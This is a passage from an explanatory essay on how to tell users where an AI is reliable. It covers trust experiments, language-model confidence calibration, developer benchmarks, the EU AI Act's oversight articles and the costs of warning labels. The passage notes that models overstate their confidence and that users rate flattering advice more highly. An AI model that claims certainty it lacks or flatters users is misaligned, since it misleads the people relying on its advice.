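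Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried to provide such a map. Their software looked for groups of cases where people relied on an AI too much or too little, and described each group in words. In each lesson, a participant tried one example, learned whether they and the AI had got it right, and then read how well people and the AI did on cases of that kind. The researchers tested this on spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and on multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

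| Who answered | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with AI and a prompt on when to rely on it | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| People with AI, after lessons and with prompts | 79.9 | 73.7 |

Lessons raised people's accuracy on pictures of traffic lights by 5.4 points. Everyone had already seen a card showing the AI's accuracy, which was 90% for pictures with more than five traffic lights and 62% for those with one to four. But people who got the card but no lessons did no better with the AI than people working alone, so showing people the AI's accuracy by category doesn't seem to have been enough.

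Whether the written descriptions caused the difference is less clear. Another group practised on examples chosen by an older method, without descriptions, and scored 80.4%, which is close enough to 82.6% that the gap could be due to chance.

The exam questions are the closest test of telling users which subjects an AI is reliable in, because the researchers chose some subjects where GPT-3.5 did unusually well and others where it did unusually badly. The lessons had no effect on this test. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI was too far ahead of people for the lessons to matter, and that its explanations already showed some of its uncertainty. Knowing that a chatbot is weak at a subject helps people only if they have something better to use instead.

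*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) therefore took the user's own ability into account. Participants used facts about someone's job and background to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each case, the researchers' software estimated the participant's chance of being right and the AI's. Among 293 people, using both estimates led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong. Doing the same for marriage advice would require a record of how good the user's own decisions about relationships had been, which nobody has.

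### Stated confidence

Unlike an accuracy rate, which describes many answers, stated confidence applies to the specific answer a user is reading. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the probability that a model internally assigned to its answer with people's estimates of the chance that it was right. The 301 participants made their estimates after reading the model's explanation.

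When one answer was right and another wrong, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' usual explanations rated the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

People also tended to overestimate the models on multiple-choice questions, partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about. The models therefore got only about half right, and participants had no reason to expect such a difficult set.

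The researchers then had the models begin some explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", and people's confidence fell. When the researchers counted only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgments were more accurate. This suggests that honest expressions of doubt would help, though nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that always matched its words to its confidence. It also means a chatbot that says "I am sure" without good reason can easily mislead people.

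Adding explanations or citations is not a dependable fix. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people trusted and relied on an AI more when they had an AI-written explanation than when they had only the source document. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while citing sources was associated with less reliance on wrong answers. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer.

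A model's stated confidence may not match its accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from 2024 and 2025 estimate how likely their answers were to be right. The estimates averaged 88%, but 79% of the answers were right. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on easy ones.

One set of questions gave a person's sex and an age they had already reached, and asked the model to guess when the person would die. The researchers could use American life tables to calculate the true chance that a guess would be close enough. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. When it only had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%.

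Models designed to reason before answering did much better on this test. Their average confidence (53.5%) was close to their average accuracy (54.2%), while the other models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. However, Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models were no better at predicting whether they would complete long software repairs, and the Claude Sonnet models in that study became more overconfident as they worked. These models are all old now, and newer ones may predict their own performance better.

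Even if a model's stated confidence is accurate, researchers can confirm this only on questions with known answers. They can check whether answers about life expectancy given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, but they can't do the same for advice that someone should leave their spouse. A user who has seen the model's percentages prove accurate on other questions might believe that one too, which would be another form of trust transfer.

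### A false-alarm rate that reassured people

Telling people about an AI's mistakes can make them trust it more. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 adults from a Canadian university looked for naval mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An automated system marked any spot where it detected a mine. It falsely marked 12% of the images without mines in one session and 24% in another. Only half of the participants knew the rate of false alarms.

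Participants who knew the rate trusted the system more, and they trusted it about as much at 24% as at 12%. They were no better at finding mines than uninformed participants, but they reported about the same number when the system gave more alarms, while uninformed participants reported more.

Equal trust at the two false-alarm rates was reasonable, because Knocton and colleagues had adjusted the system to be right on 83% of images in both sessions. It missed fewer mines in the session with more false alarms. The extra trust among informed participants is harder to assess. They may have trusted the system too little before, or they may have found it reassuring that someone had measured its faults.

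Telling users how often an alarm was right might have been more useful. At the lower rate, the system gave 39 correct alarms and 6 false ones, so an alarm was right 87% of the time. At the higher rate, it gave 45 correct alarms and 12 false ones, or 79% right. A person deciding whether to believe an alarm needs this figure, and Knocton and colleagues suggest testing it in future research.

None of these experiments tested whether a label stops trust in a chatbot's code from spreading to its advice. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues carried part of their belief about the assistant's accuracy into each new task, which suggests that a label would be most useful when a user changes the subject. To test this, researchers could have people watch a chatbot fix several programs and then ask it for personal advice. Some would see the relationship label before deciding whether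 to follow the advice, and others would see no label.

### What developers publish

Recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic show that mathematics and coding are much easier to measure than advice. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, gives a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI also calls the model "the best model for software engineering to date". For legal work, the page quotes praise from a customer, the legal AI company Harvey.

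Anthropic's figures are just as precise. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, lists the results the company published for its June 2026 models, including 99.8% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad.

These companies' safety tests include personal topics. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "user wellbeing" among its standard safety evaluations and reports mixed results on those evaluations compared with the previous model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes how safely the model handles challenging requests. But a chatbot that safely avoids encouraging violence or self-harm can still give someone poor advice about their marriage.

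Health is somewhere in between, because doctors can grade the answers. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, OpenAI uses physicians' evaluations and says a newer model is better at recognising urgent cases and asking for missing information. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, so even a rough measure of quality could help many of them.

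Any label that tells users where an AI is reliable should include a caution from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI wrote this about tests of whether the model behaves as intended, and few users will ever find it in the system card.

### What European law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, usually the developers, to supply instructions for use with any system that the Act classes as high-risk. These must cover the system's purpose, its level of accuracy and how the provider measured it, and known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system works for particular groups of people.

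Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Awareness may not be enough, since students in Skitka's flight simulator still followed wrong instructions after the researchers had explained the problem.

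The rules cover stand-alone AI systems used in areas including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. They also cover AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. They would generally not cover an ordinary chatbot that someone asks about their marriage or their firm's strategy. The instructions are meant for organisations that use AI professionally, so a private user would not normally receive them.

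The high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028. They were due to start applying to stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published on 24 July postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay allows time to publish technical standards. A separate duty already requires companies that provide or use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it.

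### The costs of warning people

If a chatbot puts a warning on every answer about relationships and 10% of those answers are bad, nine warnings in ten will come with sound advice. Knocton and colleagues describe research on a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people learn to ignore alarms that are often false. A warning that appears only when the chatbot lacks important facts, such as the other spouse's account, would be less frequent and more useful.

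People who heed a warning may miss out on good advice. Suppose a chatbot gives sound advice 75% of the time, and 1,000 people see a warning label and ask a friend instead. If the friends give sound advice 60% of the time, about 150 more people will get bad advice than if they had all used the chatbot. If the friends are right 90% of the time, about 150 fewer will. People can't learn from the label which case applies to them, and some have no friend or doctor to ask.

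Developers also benefit from making their own labels look good. In the invented coding label, 775 of the 900 shorter programs passed, so a developer could raise the success rate from 83% to 86% by leaving out the 100 longest, without stating anything false. A firm whose programs are half long and half short should expect only about 71% to pass. An outside laboratory could choose a fairer mix and keep its test questions secret, but it would need access to the model and funding that doesn't depend on a flattering result.

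A company has even more freedom when it labels advice, because it can choose what to measure. It could print user satisfaction on the label, but Cheng and colleagues found that people rated advice more highly when it flattered them. On relationship advice, the label "92% of users found this helpful" would look much more reassuring than the honest label "No accuracy rate exists."
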